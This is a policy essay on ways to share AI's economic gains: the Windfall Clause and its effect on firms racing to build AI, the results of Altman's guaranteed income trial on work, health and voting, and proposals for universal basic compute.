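The expected cost is about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. It is this low largely because the windfall is assumed to be unlikely and far off. If the firm has a 10% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the expected cost rises to about $170 billion. Directors could plausibly defend spending $650 million on goodwill, but they would struggle to defend $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore called the project time-sensitive.

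Investors may also prefer to invest in a rival that hasn't signed. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay in non-voting shares instead of cash, while selling new investors shares with a prior claim on the profits. The form of payment may matter less than they hope, because a company can sell stock to raise the cash it owes, or use cash to buy back as much stock as it has handed over.

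### A model of firms racing to build AI

O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly interested in distributing wealth more fairly. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether the clause could also make AI safer by giving firms less reason to race. They added the clause to a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

In this model, each firm has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. The losers would rather see a rival succeed than a disaster. "Enmity", *e*, measures how bad a rival's victory is for them compared with a disaster. If *e* is 0.5, it is half as bad.

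If the firms know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader's safety is Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Higher enmity (*e*) makes the runner-up more willing to take risks, so the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. If Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

Now let the winner give away a share *τ* of the prize. The firms don't value these donations as highly as their own profits, and *d* measures how bad they find them on the same scale as *e*. The clause has the effect of replacing *e* with

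*e* × (1 − *τ*) ÷ (1 − *τd*).

If the winner gives away half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 and safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 despite its donation, because the prize is much more likely to exist. The runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.47. A pledge of about 65% would remove the risk of disaster.

Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by joining. In their standard case of two firms that don't yet know who is ahead, both do better even if the winner must give away everything, as long as *d* is no higher than about 0.4. They also find firms more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors. A firm that signs early and later learns it is ahead would usually want a weaker clause, but would still prefer the one it signed to none.

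These results are encouraging, but they rely on much larger pledges than the 2020 brackets would produce. Under those brackets, a firm whose profits equal 2% of world output would give away about 10% of its profits. In the example above, a 10% pledge raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.44.

Bova and colleagues also assume that there is a single winner, that a disaster hurts all firms equally, and that the winner keeps its word. In their model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs it, so one refusal stops it. They leave races with several winners, repeated negotiations, and competitors other than firms, such as governments, to future research.

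Another model, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives a similar result. If two rivals split the gains from AGI equally, neither has a reason to deploy it early just to be first. The paper suggests a windfall clause as a way to share the gains, but the 2020 version of the clause would pay an outside body rather than paying the losing firm directly.

### Who would steer the money

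Bova and colleagues assume in their model that winners and losers like the donations equally well, which is hard to believe if the winner chooses where the money goes. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the winner would choose in practice. A chief executive can normally spend perhaps a few percent of a company's profits as they wish, but under the clause they might direct half. They could not spend this money on themselves, but they could support political causes with it. Larks thinks rival executives would then race even harder, to stop someone whose politics they dislike from controlling trillions of dollars.

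Bova and colleagues' equations support part of this. If the winner values the donations as highly as its own profits, and the losers dislike the donations as much as the winner's success, the clause has no effect on safety. For the clause to make the race worse, as Larks expects, managers must also care more about money they can direct than about profits that go to shareholders. This seems plausible for executives with strong political views and a small stake in the company.

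Readers of *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* proposed remedies in the comments. Misha Yagudin asked whether the company's board could oversee the donations. Larks doubted this would help much, because many technology founders hold extra votes or have filled their boards with friends. Ben West suggested letting shareholders direct the money in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would reduce executives' incentive to race, but noted that for shareholders who already give to charity, it might be the same as having no clause. A reader pointed out in another comment that West's proposal would also favor the rich, who own far more stock than everyone else.

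West's better reply was that the 2020 proposal sends the money to a body outside the firm's control. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three such bodies:

| Body | Who would benefit | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | People reached by the most cost-effective welfare projects | Expert managers from different countries, with several approving each grant |
| Windfall Trust | Every living person, equally | Trustees with a legal duty to the beneficiaries |
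| AI for Good Fund | People helped by uses of AI that serve the UN's development goals | A board that could include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives |

West is right about the proposal, but Larks replied that they knew of no firm that had set up a legally binding trust of this kind, and thought management would probably have a large say in its makeup. O'Keefe and colleagues mention popular elections as one way to choose the people who distribute the money, but they also suggest giving firms some influence over spending to win their cooperation. A separate legal body can still have nearly the same directors as the company that funds it, as the OpenAI Foundation does.

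Even an independent distributor would hold a lot of power. Governments and charities would come to depend on a body that gave away $250 billion a year, and whoever appointed its managers could influence all of those recipients. O'Keefe and colleagues propose safeguards such as barring managers from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country and giving an outside party the right to sue managers for misusing funds.

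None of this would give the public a say over the AI itself. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause shares out profits but "does not distribute control", and they recommend that any shares a firm donates carry no votes. The Windfall Trust they sketch may be an exception, because it might offer to buy the firm or its assets, perhaps with the consent of a majority of living people. They present this as a benefit to the firm's investors. The public's income could buy control of the company this way, but only if the owners agreed to sell.

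### If a firm broke its promise

A firm that owed money under the clause would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world, and it could save hundreds of billions of dollars a year by not paying. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the firm might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. Their suggested precautions include choosing a country with reliable courts and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm win a lawsuit.

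Even an honest court might have no adequate remedy. Under English law, the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which compensate for the other side's loss. If a firm breaks the contract before it has earned a windfall, the distributor has lost only a chance of future money. A judge who considers that chance too speculative will award nothing for it. Courts can also order a firm to keep its promise, but they rarely do if damages seem adequate. They will not do so if the distributor gave nothing in exchange, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith.

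A firm that has signed the clause could avoid it by selling its AI business to a company that has not signed, shortly before the AI becomes hugely profitable. It would take shares in the buyer as payment and pass them on to its own shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the firm would gain nothing from a sale, because the price would count toward its profits and fall under the clause. That works if the price reflects what the business is worth. If only insiders know its value, they can accept a price that keeps the firm's profits below the threshold, and the distributor would have to prove in court that they knew the business was worth more.

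Better drafting could make the promise easier to enforce. The contract could appoint a panel of experts to set damages, or give the distributor duties of its own so that the promise is not a pure gift. A firm could also promise a special class of shares instead of cash, since courts more readily order someone to hand over something that has no substitute. However, *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that unsupportive shareholders could make a clause based on shares practically impossible. It also mentions a small risk that competition authorities would strike down a clause adopted by the whole industry.

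O'Keefe and colleagues expect U.S. courts to treat the clause as a binding contract or charitable pledge. They also think shareholders would have only about three years after a firm signs to challenge it. This protects the promise against the firm's own investors, but it doesn't settle how much a court would award if the firm broke it.

### What became of the idea

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. O'Keefe said in 2019 that the project had pitched it informally in a few places and received generally positive reactions, but had held no formal talks. In 2026, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* still described a trust for all living people as a proposal by researchers. OpenAI's profit cap was the closest equivalent in practice. The stock gift Anthropic announced in October 2026 does not depend on extreme profits. Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that OpenAI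 was among the companies still exploring ways to share their profits.

One likely reason is that the promise has become more expensive. A windfall seemed remote in 2020, but AI companies now tell investors that enormous profits are a real prospect. A public pledge is much easier to make. The AI Pledge for Humanity, which has more than 1,000 signers, calls on people who benefit from AI to share their gains and support a permanent income for everyone, but it is not a contract with a windfall function.

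The Windfall Trust is now the name of a real organization. It began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. According to the institute's *The Windfall Trust*, the project aimed to design a fund in which every person on Earth would own a share. The fund would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and eventually provide a minimum income for everyone. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

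Yelizarova's essay develops this plan and suggests sources of money beyond voluntary pledges. The fund could acquire stakes in AI companies and their suppliers early, since a shareholder's claim is harder to evade than a promise about profits. AI companies could require customers that replace much of their workforce to pay into the fund as a condition of using the most advanced systems. Governments could also tax the gains from AI and pass on part of the revenue. Yelizarova admits that the fund might buy into the wrong companies, AI firms might refuse to act together, and governments would find it hard to coordinate.

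The organization has since turned toward advising governments. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator" that helps governments and societies prepare for AI's economic effects. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* offers to help countries develop their own plans for economic disruption. The organization is still in contact with the companies the clause would have bound. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, the two organizations brought 46 leaders from AI companies, labor, civil society and international bodies to Washington in July 2026 to identify steps worth taking that year under two very different scenarios.

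## Cash for everyone: basic income and the study Altman funded

The simplest way to share money from a windfall fund or a tax on AI companies would be to send people cash. Altman began funding research on this idea in 2016, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit. The resulting trial measured how regular payments affect people's work, spending, health and political participation.

### Basic, guaranteed and high income

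A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. Recipients don't have to look for work, and they can spend the money as they like. Billionaires receive it too, although they may pay far more than that in tax.

A guaranteed income offers the same freedom but usually goes only to people with low incomes. In practice the terms overlap. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) analyzed a list of American pilots from the Stanford Basic Income Lab, which defines guaranteed income as "any program that disburses regular, unconditional cash payments".

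Most welfare benefits, by contrast, shrink as the recipient earns more. If a benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of wages, someone who earns another $100 is only $50 better off and has less reason to work. A basic income doesn't reduce the reward for work in this way, but it may still lead people to work less because they can afford more free time. Economists call this the income effect.

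Musk's "universal high income" would be larger than a basic income has to be, and it depends on AI and robots producing far more than today's economy does. A government could start a modest basic income now if taxpayers accepted the cost. Researchers can also test a basic income by giving people monthly payments, but such a trial can't show how people would live in the much richer economy that Musk's version requires.

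### How the trial worked

Altman often said that some form of basic income might be necessary as AI replaced workers. That belief drove the study he funded, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Elizabeth Rhodes, the research director, works at OpenResearch, the nonprofit lab that Altman founded. She told the journalist Chris Hayes that nobody else was running such a study in the United States in 2016.

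Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, which they revised in January 2026. Participants were aged 21 to 40, had 2019 household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty line, and lived in northern Illinois or north central Texas, in areas ranging from Chicago and Dallas to rural counties. The organizers excluded people who received certain disability benefits or lived in subsidized housing, because the payments might have caused them to lose that support. Illinois passed a law to protect recipients' food stamps and other benefits.

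About 87% of participants joined after receiving letters offering "$50 or more" a month, so they had no reason to expect $1,000. Another 12% responded to advertisements in an app that people use to check their food stamp balance, and 1% to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Enrollment ran from October 2019 to October 2020, and everyone who joined received $50 a month until it ended.

The researchers then randomly chose 1,000 of the 3,000 participants to receive $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000, the control group, continued to receive $50 a month. Average household income before the trial was about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by roughly 40%.

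People who receive nothing from a study often stop answering its questions, which can make the control group unrepresentative. The $50 payments helped prevent this. About 97% of participants completed the main survey after 18 months of payments, and 96% did after 30 months. Response rates in the two groups differed by only 1.7 percentage points at 18 months and 3.2 points at 30 months. Most participants also let the researchers consult official records, but the team could match only about 70% of those who agreed to state payroll data.

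Published accounts of Altman's contribution conflict. JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* attributes the $14 million to Altman in its headline, but calls the whole trial "a $14 million study" in the text. The trial cost more than that, since the $1,000 payments came to $36 million and the $50 payments to another $3.6 million. If Altman gave $14 million, it would have covered a little over a third of the payments. Other private donors contributed, and federal research grants helped pay for the design, data collection and analysis.

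Altman's involvement is a reason to check who did the research. Six researchers wrote the employment paper, two at OpenResearch and four at universities. They registered their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

### Effects on work and income

The table compares people who received $1,000 a month with the control group. Each true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of its estimate.

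| Outcome | Control group's average | Effect of the larger payment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 63% | −4.1 percentage points | 1.7 points |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| Hours worked per week, with partner's hours included | 40.7 | −2.5 | 0.8 |
| Wages and salary per year | $22,000 | −$1,600 | $900 |
| Household income per year, excluding the payments | $48,200 | −$4,300 | $1,000 |
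| Spending per month | $4,169 | +$284 | $49 |

The money caused people to work somewhat less. It could have lowered employment by as little as 1 percentage point or as much as 7, and working time by anywhere from almost nothing to two and a half hours a week. The employment figure in the table combines surveys, which alone show a fall of 2.3 points, and payroll records, which alone show a fall of 6.6.

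After weighing several measures, Vivalt and colleagues conclude that the program lowered recipients' own incomes, not counting the payments, by about $1,800 a year. For households, they prefer an estimated reduction of $3,200 to the $4,300 in the table, which relies on answers to a single broad question. For every extra dollar the program paid, a household brought in about 28 cents less from other sources. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did.

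Recipients nevertheless earned more during the trial than before it. Wages for low-paid workers were rising fast, and the control group's average household income rose from about $29,900 before the trial to $48,200 in the later surveys. Recipients' household income rose to about $43,900.

Most of the reduction came from people who left their main job or took longer to find one. The average spell without work lasted 7.8 months in the control group and 0.8 months longer among recipients. The researchers found no sign that this delay let people hold out for better work, as supporters of cash payments hope it will. Recipients who had jobs earned 13 cents an hour less than workers in the control group. That difference could easily be chance, but a gain of more than 58 cents an hour is unlikely. Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure, with no noticeable increase in childcare or exercise.

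Recipients in their twenties reduced their work the most, and some may have gone back to school. Their estimated gains in education were also larger, but the education results are too uncertain to establish that they did.

The payments increased interest in starting a business. Recipients were more willing to take financial risks, and they scored higher on questions such as whether they had a business idea and how likely they were to start a business within five years. But few acted on this interest, and the estimated effect on business activity was close to zero, although the data are consistent with an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points. Those who did start businesses began with small ones, such as printing T-shirts or buying a vending machine for an apartment block.

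### Where the money went

Recipients reported spending $284 a month more than the control group, which is 30% of the extra $950 they received. Lower earnings account for another 28%. Almost none of the money went into savings, so about 44 cents of every dollar is missing from the surveys. The researchers think people spent most of this too, because household surveys usually miss a good deal of spending.

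A companion paper, which Miller co-wrote and summarizes in *New Research*, covers household finances in more detail. Spending rose most on housing, food and cars. Recipients acquired slightly more financial assets but also took on more debt, so their net worth barely changed. This estimate is imprecise, and Vivalt and colleagues give a range from a $2,000 loss to a $5,000 gain. Even a $5,000 gain would be small next to the $36,000 that each person received.

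Credit scores improved, and recipients felt better about their finances, but they did not miss fewer debt payments or go bankrupt less often. Rhodes told Hayes that recipients could more easily pay for an emergency out of cash or savings, but also had more emergencies to pay for, partly because more of them now owned cars or rented a home.

### Health, stress and children

According to Miller's summary of the health paper, stress and food insecurity fell considerably in the first year, but the improvements did not last. Mental health also improved at first, but by the second year the researchers could rule out even very small gains. Life satisfaction rose initially and then returned to the control group's level.

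Physical health did not improve in surveys or blood tests. Recipients used hospitals and emergency departments more, and their medical spending rose by about $20 a month. They were also more likely to report a disability, by 4.2 percentage points over the control group's 31%, possibly because they saw doctors more often and received more diagnoses. This difference was no longer statistically significant by the final survey.

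It isn't clear why the early benefits faded. People may have got used to the money, as some research on happiness predicts. The first year also coincided with the worst of the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 may have relieved more worry than it did later.

A newer paper from the team, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, reports that recipients spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. Parents also reported more stress and developmental difficulties in their children, perhaps because they were watching more carefully. School records showed little change in most educational outcomes. The poorest parents improved their parenting the most and used more and better childcare. The payments did not affect how many children people had.

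### Cash and political engagement

People who receive a basic income can influence AI companies only through politics, so the cash might give them some power over those companies if it made them more politically active.

Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) tested this with the same participants in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*. They had good reason to expect an effect, because people with higher incomes vote more and, according to a well-known theory called the resource model, taking part in politics requires money, time and knowledge that poorer people lack. The trial gave participants a lot more money and a little more free time.

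Recipients did not become more likely to vote. The researchers used official records of registration and turnout, so this result doesn't depend on people's memory or honesty. David Broockman, a political scientist at Berkeley, described it to Hayes as a "pretty precise zero effect on voter turnout". Recipients also didn't know more about politics or follow the news more closely than the control group.

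Richer people usually vote at higher rates than poorer people. If money itself caused that gap, the payments should have closed part of it, but Broockman and colleagues can rule out an effect that large. Broockman suggests that people's upbringing and early opportunities may lead them both to earn more and to vote more.

The money also did not significantly change party loyalty, opinions on policy, trust in institutions or support for democracy, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. When interviewers asked which policies would help them most, participants tended to put affordable health care, education and housing ahead of cash. Some were glad of the payments but doubted that a government could run such a program well, or thought that other people would misuse it.

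There were a few small exceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, recipients felt about 2 points warmer toward both their own racial group and others. They also became more favorable to their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. The researchers think people in a better mood may have judged everyone a little more kindly.

There is weaker evidence that recipients came to value work more, though they worked less on average, and that they became more supportive of work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Broockman suggested that recipients may have wanted to show the interviewers that they weren't the sort to misuse free money, or that they may have credited their own effort when their lives improved.

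The source of the money may matter more than the amount. Participants knew that the payments did not come from the government. Broockman contrasts this with public benefits that appear to have raised turnout, such as Alaska's oil dividend and Oregon's Medicaid lottery. He also cites research by Brian Hamel on two New Deal programs. The Works Progress Administration, which hired people directly, won votes for the Democrats, but the Public Works Administration, which paid private employers to hire people, did not. People may get more involved in politics when they can see that a benefit depends on it.

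This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because nobody received the same $1,000 a month from a government. Evidence from Norway also complicates it. Geys and Sørensen, in *The causal effect of affluence on voter turnout*, found that lottery wins in the years just before an election made people 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to vote, although no politician can take credit for a lottery win. The two results may be compatible, because the American trial could have missed an effect that small. A simple comparison of turnout between groups of 1,000 and 2,000 people has a margin of error of up to about 4 points. Adjusting for how often people voted before would reduce it, but might not reduce it enough.

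If an AI company or its charity sent people money, it would be more like this trial than a public benefit. Going by these results, recipients would be no more likely to vote on how the company should be regulated. A tax-funded basic income might engage them more, since the government would visibly be paying.

### The argument over the headlines

The first results came out in July 2024, and people who work on cash programs soon complained about the coverage. In *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, Gerena (2024) objected that many reporters and pundits had concluded that guaranteed income makes people "less productive", though he accepted that recipients worked slightly less. He has a stake in the argument because he heads UpTogether, a nonprofit that manages guaranteed income programs around the country.

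Eva Vivalt, the economist who led the employment paper, thinks the press has erred in the other direction. In The Argument's *Giving people money helped less than I thought it would*, she says that larger and more credible studies tend to find worse effects, but that journalists seem to prefer small pilots with good news. The article itself calls the disappointing results of several large trials close to definitive.

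Gerena is right that the fall in work was moderate, and economists whom the researchers surveyed beforehand had predicted it fairly well. The lost tax revenue would also be small, at about 4 cents for each dollar paid out. The absence of lasting gains in health, job quality or education is a bigger problem for supporters, who have often promised such gains. The same economists had also expected wages and education to improve more than they did in the trial.

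The trial's results lend some support to Vivalt's complaint about small pilots. If the researchers had stopped after a year, they would have reported that cash made people happier and less stressed. Smaller payments may also have smaller effects on work. Vivalt and colleagues point to a program in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for less than a year, and to Baby's First Years, which paid new mothers $333 a month for six years. Neither had a detectable effect on employment.

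Much of the dispute is about what cash is for. The payments did poorly as an investment in better jobs and health. But they also let recipients buy more and take more time off, which are benefits in themselves. Rhodes told The 19th (2024) that asking whether cash is good is like asking whether food is good. She also said that none of the 156 people the team regularly interviewed described the money as bad for them.

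### Limits of the trial

A trial with 1,000 recipients can't show what would happen if everyone received the money. Landlords might raise rents if all their tenants had another $1,000 a month, and employers might raise wages to keep their staff. The government would also have to fund the payments, probably through higher taxes. Vivalt and colleagues say these effects need further research. They also found signs that recipients above the poverty line cut their work more than poorer ones did. A universal payment might therefore reduce work by more than the trial suggests, since most of its recipients would be better off than the participants.

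A payment for life could have different effects from one that stops after three years. Few people would give up a career for a temporary income, but with a permanent one some might, and others might begin a degree too long for three years of payments to cover. Recipients looked for work more actively in the final year, probably because they knew the money was about to end. They otherwise paid little attention to the deadline. They saved almost none of the money, although a standard economic model predicts that they would have saved about 90% of it.

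The trial also provides little evidence about a world without jobs, which is the situation Altman had in mind. Jobs were plentiful for most of the trial, and the payment supplemented people's wages. If AI eliminated those wages, the same $12,000 a year would replace only about 40% of the average participating household's original income. Whether cash discourages work would also matter much less if employers no longer needed many workers.

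The trial also could not measure how much power a payer has over the people it pays. The organizers promised the money for three years and attached no conditions, so recipients had nothing to lose by criticizing them. A company that paid people indefinitely, and could cut the payments at any time, would have far more influence. Some critics expect such payments to make people dependent and quiet. Recipients in the trial did not become less politically active, but they did not have to worry that speaking out would end their payments.

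### Altman's change of mind

Altman told Nicholas Thompson (2026), the chief executive of The Atlantic, that his belief in basic income had weakened and that he was now more interested in collective ownership. The interview, *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson*, was released on April 29. JBizNews reports that Altman still thought a fixed cash payment could be useful, but Weeks quotes him as saying that it "does not get at what we're really going to need".

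Altman had already said in an interview with the podcaster Theo Von that he preferred "universal basic wealth". According to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, he reasoned that people want agency and a stake in the future, and that a share of what AI produces would give them more of both than a monthly check.

Altman's objection is strongest against a payment that never changes. Suppose the average income is $60,000 and everyone receives $12,000, a fifth of the average. If AI raised the average to $240,000 and the payment stayed the same, the payment would be only a twentieth of it. A government could avoid this by tying the payment to national income, so the problem is with fixed amounts rather than with cash. Unlike a fixed payment, ownership would also expose people to losses if AI companies did badly.

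The trial gives Altman's new position some support. People who received the larger monthly payments ended up with about the same net worth as those who received $50 a month, so the extra cash did not leave them owning more. If the aim is for everyone to hold a stake in AI, someone will have to give people that stake directly and decide whether it comes with a vote.

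## Shares of computing power: universal basic compute

In May 2024, two months before the first results of his cash trial came out, Altman wondered on the *All-In* podcast whether the future would look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Instead of cash, each person would receive a share of compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI systems.

### From a slice of GPT-7 to a trillion tokens

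In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, Altman imagined everybody getting "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. They would get "not dollars" but part of the productivity. GPT-7 did not exist, and Altman said in the same interview that even GPT-4 was too expensive for OpenAI to offer to free users. TechSpot noted that he never went into further detail. Earlier that year, he had called compute "the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*.

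In his February 2025 essay "Three Observations", Altman worried that AI could upset the balance of power between capital and labor. He was open to "strange-sounding ideas" such as a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. But he added that simply driving down the cost of AI might have the same effect.

Altman developed the idea further that July in This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), an episode of Theo Von's podcast. He said that some jobs would disappear completely, though he expected people to keep finding new ones. According to eWeek, he outlined one future in which powerful AI is free and makes everyone richer, and another in which its value goes to its owners and society needs a new way to share wealth. His "crazy idea" was to divide part of the world's AI capacity equally among everyone. Each share would be measured in tokens, the small units of text that models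 read and write. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes him as saying "Everybody gets one trillion tokens", which people could trade, pool or sell.

In January 2026 Altman liked a much smaller, commercial version. A forum post about *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* quotes him saying it would be "cool" if people who pay for OpenAI's pro model could spend their token budgets on other services. By April he was talking about collective ownership, which might be of compute, company shares or "something else". In two years he had gone from a slice of one company's model to a share of the world's computing capacity, and then to ownership that might not involve compute.

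### An allowance, a claim or a machine

"Universal basic compute" could mean at least three things. One is an allowance of computing power that only the recipient can use, like the minutes in a phone plan. Another is a claim on computing power that the recipient can sell. People could also own the machines, or a share of a data center, and collect rent from the companies that use them.

| What people receive | Who sets the price | Who sets the rules of use | Who chooses the model |
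|---|---|---|---|
| Usage allowance | The supplier, which decides how much of each model the allowance covers | The supplier | The supplier |
| Tradable claim | Buyers and sellers, though few buyers will pay more than the supplier charges | The supplier, whoever ends up using the claim | The supplier, unless several companies accept the claim |
| Ownership of the machines | Owners and the companies that rent from them | The owners or their manager, within the law | Usually the company renting the machines |

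Altman's 2024 remark mostly describes a tradable claim, since people could resell their slice. But he also said they would "own part of" the productivity, which sounds more like the third version.

Owning machines could give people some control, because an owner can refuse to rent them out. But one person with one chip in a large data center would have little influence, and a manager would make the decisions. Trammell and Ho imagine more direct control, in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment and has a switch that can redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. People could then withhold their machines, much as workers withhold their labor in a strike. Trammell and Ho include this "kill switch" as an extreme case to illustrate the principle, and warn that it could be immensely risky.

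Governments already provide some computing power. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes American and European programs that supply it on a large scale, but finds that they are far from giving users control over how it is governed. It argues that the organizations that control the compute also decide what gets built and evaluated. If so, people who can use a public data center but have no say in running it still depend on the priorities of those who do.

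### What a monthly allowance would be worth

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the price of text from a model as capable as GPT-4 at about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 and less than $1.50 in early 2025. If everyone received 100 million such tokens a month, or roughly 75 million English words, each person's monthly share would cost $150 at $1.50 per million.

The allowance would lose its cash value quickly if prices kept falling. According to Altman's essay, the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. The prices above imply a slower fall, about 6.3-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for only part of the decline. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) estimates that the price of a data-center chip, relative to the work it can do, falls by about 30% a year.

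| Yearly fall in the token price | Value now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $150 | $15 | $1.50 |
| 6.3-fold | $150 | $24 | $3.75 |
| 30% | $150 | $105 | $74 |

A person who uses all 100 million tokens can still do the same work with them after two years, but may earn less from it because everyone else can buy the same help for almost nothing. An allowance that always covered the newest model might hold its price better, but it would cost more to provide.

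Someone who has no use for the tokens could sell them, but buyers will want a discount because they can already get them from the supplier for $150. Whoever arranges the sale may also want a fee. If the seller receives 80% of the supplier's price, they make $120 in the first month. A year later, after a tenfold fall in that price, they make $12. They would have been better off with $150 in cash from the start. The discount would probably grow if millions of people tried to sell at once.

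Altman's trillion tokens would be worth far more at these prices, $1.5 million per person. Giving that to eight billion people would cost about 100 times the world's yearly output. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month, so a trillion would last that user ten months. Altman was talking about the future, and his figure becomes affordable if prices fall far enough. If they fell tenfold each year for four years, a trillion tokens would be worth $150, and giving that many to everyone would cost $1.2 trillion, or about 1% of today's world output.

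### A number of tokens or a share of capacity

The value of a fixed share of the world's AI capacity could change very differently from the value of a fixed number of tokens. Suppose the token price falls tenfold in a year while the world produces 20 times as many tokens. A person whose share used to yield 100 million tokens a month, worth $150, now gets 2 billion, worth $300. A fixed 100 million tokens would now be worth only $15. If production rose just fivefold, the share would be worth $75 a month. A share's value depends on total world spending on AI, and Altman expects lower prices to lead to much more use.

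Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, give a theoretical reason to prefer a claim on hardware. They describe the economy's output as

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*)),

where *K* is physical capital, including chips and robots, *H* is human mental work and *AI* is the work of AI software. Production needs both machines and the thinking that directs them, and having much more of one is of little use without more of the other. In such an economy, most of the income goes to whichever necessary input is scarce.

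As long as some essential tasks need people, human work is scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, hardware becomes the scarce input, because companies can copy software almost instantly but have to build new chips. Growiec and colleagues conclude that in the long run the share of income going to physical capital approaches 100%, while the shares going to human work and AI software approach zero. Software's share may rise sharply before it falls.

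By this reasoning, a right to part of the income from all chips and robots would keep up with the economy, while income from AI software would fall behind, which is why Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on tokens to become ineffective. But their framework doesn't specify how much monopoly power companies have. A company with no serious rival might keep charging far more than its hardware costs, and people would then do better with a stake in the company than in its chips.

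Chips lose value quickly, so a single chip would make a poor lifelong gift. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked second-hand prices of two Nvidia data-center chips to March 2026. By then, the A100, released in May 2020, had lost 84% of its launch price and sold for $1,900. The V100, released two years earlier, had lost more than 99% and sold for $60. On average, the A100's price fell by slightly less than 30% a year and the V100's by nearly half. People who owned machines would have to spend much of the rent they earned on replacements to keep their share of the world's capacity.

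### Whether compute is better than cash

Compute is a productive asset that can be worth far more to a user than it costs. Fortune (2025) reported Altman's example of a coding task that once took an expert days and that AI did in five minutes for less than a dollar's worth of tokens. But anyone with a dollar could have bought those tokens, so the example supports giving people cash as much as giving them compute.

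Trammell and Ho raise this problem for every plan that gives people capital instead of money, since people can use a basic income to buy bonds, shares or equipment. They offer three possible reasons to give the capital directly. People might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated control of capital might endanger everyone, and individuals have little reason to consider that danger when they decide what to buy. A government might also acquire or manage the capital more cheaply than millions of people could.

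The first two reasons support giving people lasting assets that they cannot easily sell. A monthly batch of tokens does little to address either reason, because people use the tokens up or sell them and own no more at the end of the month than before. The cash trial's participants saved almost none of their payments and might have treated tokens the same way.

A shortage would make the case for an allotment much stronger. In Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman describes OpenAI as always short of compute. A company that cannot serve everyone may raise its prices or limit use, and a guaranteed quantity would protect people from both. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) found that rental prices for budget chips on one marketplace, which had been stable for six months, rose 90% within two weeks of the release of a cryptocurrency mining program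 in May 2026, though other demand may have contributed. If token prices rose that much, $150 would buy only 53 million tokens instead of 100 million.

*AI Token Futures Market* describes some suppliers as selling below cost to win customers, so token prices might also rise if those suppliers stop. A guaranteed number of tokens protects people from higher prices only if the guarantee also covers the quality of the model. Otherwise a company can provide the tokens on an old model and charge extra for the one people need. A government could also protect people by raising cash payments when token prices rise.

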